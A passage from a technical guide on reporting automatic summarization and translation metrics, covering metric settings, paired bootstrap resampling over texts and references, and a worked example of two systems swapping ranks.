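5. Save the score of every system on every text against every reference. Hugging Face's default output is a single figure, the middle of 1,000 resampled averages, and Grusky found that Google's resampling code has no fixed random seed, so the figure can shift slightly between runs. Setting "use_aggregator" to false returns one score per text instead.

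sacreBLEU makes the third step easy by printing a signature with each score, such as "nrefs:1|case:mixed|eff:no|tok:13a|smooth:exp|version:2.0.0". It records the number of references, the treatment of capital letters, the way the program splits text into words, the smoothing method and the version. Splitting matters most in languages written without spaces. In one example from the documentation, the same Japanese output scores 2.1 with the default method and 14.5 with a method designed for Japanese.

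The settings code that *bert-score 0.3.13* prints omits the number of references, so authors have to add it. No common ROUGE program prints an equivalent line. A sufficient description for ROUGE would be: "ROUGE-L F1, rouge_score 0.1.2, rougeLsum, stemming on, mean over five references for each of 100 texts."

### Resampling texts and references

Lin's script and sacreBLEU resample the texts 1,000 times by default and report a 95% interval to estimate how much a score would change with another test set.

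An interval for a single system is of limited use, according to the sacreBLEU documentation, because hard texts lower every system's score. The difference between two systems on the same texts matters more. In one of the documentation's examples, two translation systems score 55.9 and 56.3 on the character-based metric chrF, each with an interval of ±0.5. The intervals overlap widely, but the difference is significant in a paired test, which compares the systems on the same texts (p = 0.024). The same systems score 26.6 and 26.7 on BLEU, and that difference is not significant (p = 0.31).

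The references can be part of the same procedure. In this pseudocode, "combine" is the chosen rule, such as the mean or the maximum:

```
score[s][i][j] = score of system s on text i against reference j
n texts, M references per text, k references to use per text

repeat 10,000 times:
    set total[s] = 0 for every system s
    draw n texts with replacement
    for each drawn text i:
        draw k of its M references without replacement
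        for each system s:
            add combine(score[s][i][j] for the drawn j) to total[s]
    record (total[A] - total[B]) / n

interval  = 2.5th to 97.5th percentile of the recorded differences
flip rate = share of draws that reverse the order found with all the data
```

Each draw must use the same texts and references for every system, or the comparison is no longer paired. For BLEU, the program must recount the matches for each draw instead of adding up saved scores.

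The draws reproduce the right amount of noise. As before, T is the variance of two systems' score difference from text to text, and R is what the choice of a reference adds. Under the mean, a text's difference averaged over all M references has a variance of T + R/M. Choosing k of the M references adds R/k − R/M, so the total is

T + R/k

which is the variance for a new text with k new references. This remains true when k equals M, unlike in the tests of rank stability, which redraw only the references.

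When the score is the maximum over references, drawing the references with replacement would make the averages too low, because some draws would contain the same reference twice and the duplicate cannot raise the maximum.

The calculation assumes that the references for different texts are independent. If the same four people or agencies each wrote a reference for every text, one writer's habits affect the whole test, and drawing references text by text hides this. Zouhar and Bojar's Czech translations, where each set came from one source, are an example. With so few writers, the simplest solution is to report a separate ranking for each writer's set.

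### Two systems that change places

Suppose that two systems, A and B, have the following ROUGE-L scores on three texts with two references each.

| Text | Reference | A | B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first | 36 | 28 | +8 |
| 1 | second | 31 | 29 | +2 |
| 2 | first | 30 | 29 | +1 |
| 2 | second | 24 | 31 | −7 |
| 3 | first | 39 | 31 | +8 |
| 3 | second | 26 | 28 | −2 |

With only the first references, A scores higher than B, 35.0 to 29.3, but with only the second references, B scores higher, 29.3 to 27.0. Picking one reference for each text gives eight possible reference sets, and B scores higher with two of them.

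With the mean over both references, A leads B 31.0 to 29.3. Its leads on the three texts are 5, −3 and 3. Three texts can be drawn with replacement in 27 equally likely ways, and B leads in seven of them, a flip rate of 26%. The 95% interval for A's mean lead runs from −3 to 5. If each drawn text is scored against only one random reference (k = 1), the flip rate rises to 29%.

With the maximum, A leads by 35.0 to 30.3, and its leads on the three texts become 7, −1 and 8. B now wins only if all three draws pick the second text, so the flip rate is 4%. A therefore looks like a doubtful winner under one rule and a safe one under the other, so the paper has to state which rule it used. Three texts are far too few for a real interval, but the calculation is the same for 300.

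A paper that compares only a few systems can print the flip rate for each pair. With 20 systems there are 190 pairs, and even if all the systems were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would still produce about nine or ten significant differences. In that case it is better to group systems that can't be reliably ranked from the data, or to use a stricter threshold.

### When there is only one reference

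If each text has one reference, k and M are both 1, and the procedure only draws texts. The interval still includes noise from the references, because each text has a different one, and the variance is T + R. But we can't estimate T and R separately from these data, so we can't tell whether a second reference would have made the comparison more precise. We also can't compute an interval for a single summary's score.

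Resampling also can't detect a bias that all the references share. If we resampled the news articles on which BRIO outscored GPT-3, BRIO would lead almost every time and the confidence interval would be narrow, even though people more often preferred GPT-3's summaries.

A second reference for a sample of perhaps 50 texts, by writers who didn't write the first, would provide much of the missing information. For each text, a researcher computes A's lead against each reference, then estimates R as half the average squared gap between the two leads. In the example, the gaps are 6, 8 and 10, so R is about 33. The variance of the three average leads is about 17, which should equal T + R/2, so T is below 1. Almost all the noise in the example therefore comes from the references, and more references per text would help. In real data, most of the noise may well come from the texts instead.

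If no more references are available, SummEval's evidence on stability favours BLEURT and METEOR over ROUGE and BLEU for ranking systems. But with one reference, BLEURT usually correlated less strongly than ROUGE with expert ratings of single summaries, so it is safer to report BLEURT or METEOR alongside ROUGE-L and not claim that one system is better when the metrics disagree.

The correlations behind such advice are uncertain too. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2021) used resampling to put confidence intervals around the correlations between metrics and human ratings. The intervals were wide, and many metrics did not improve significantly on ROUGE, though BERTScore and the question-answering metric QAEval did in some settings. The intervals were wide partly because the number of systems was small. With 16 systems,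 as in SummEval's expert ratings, a Pearson correlation of 0.60 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.15 to 0.84, so a metric that reaches 0.70 on the same systems is not clearly better.
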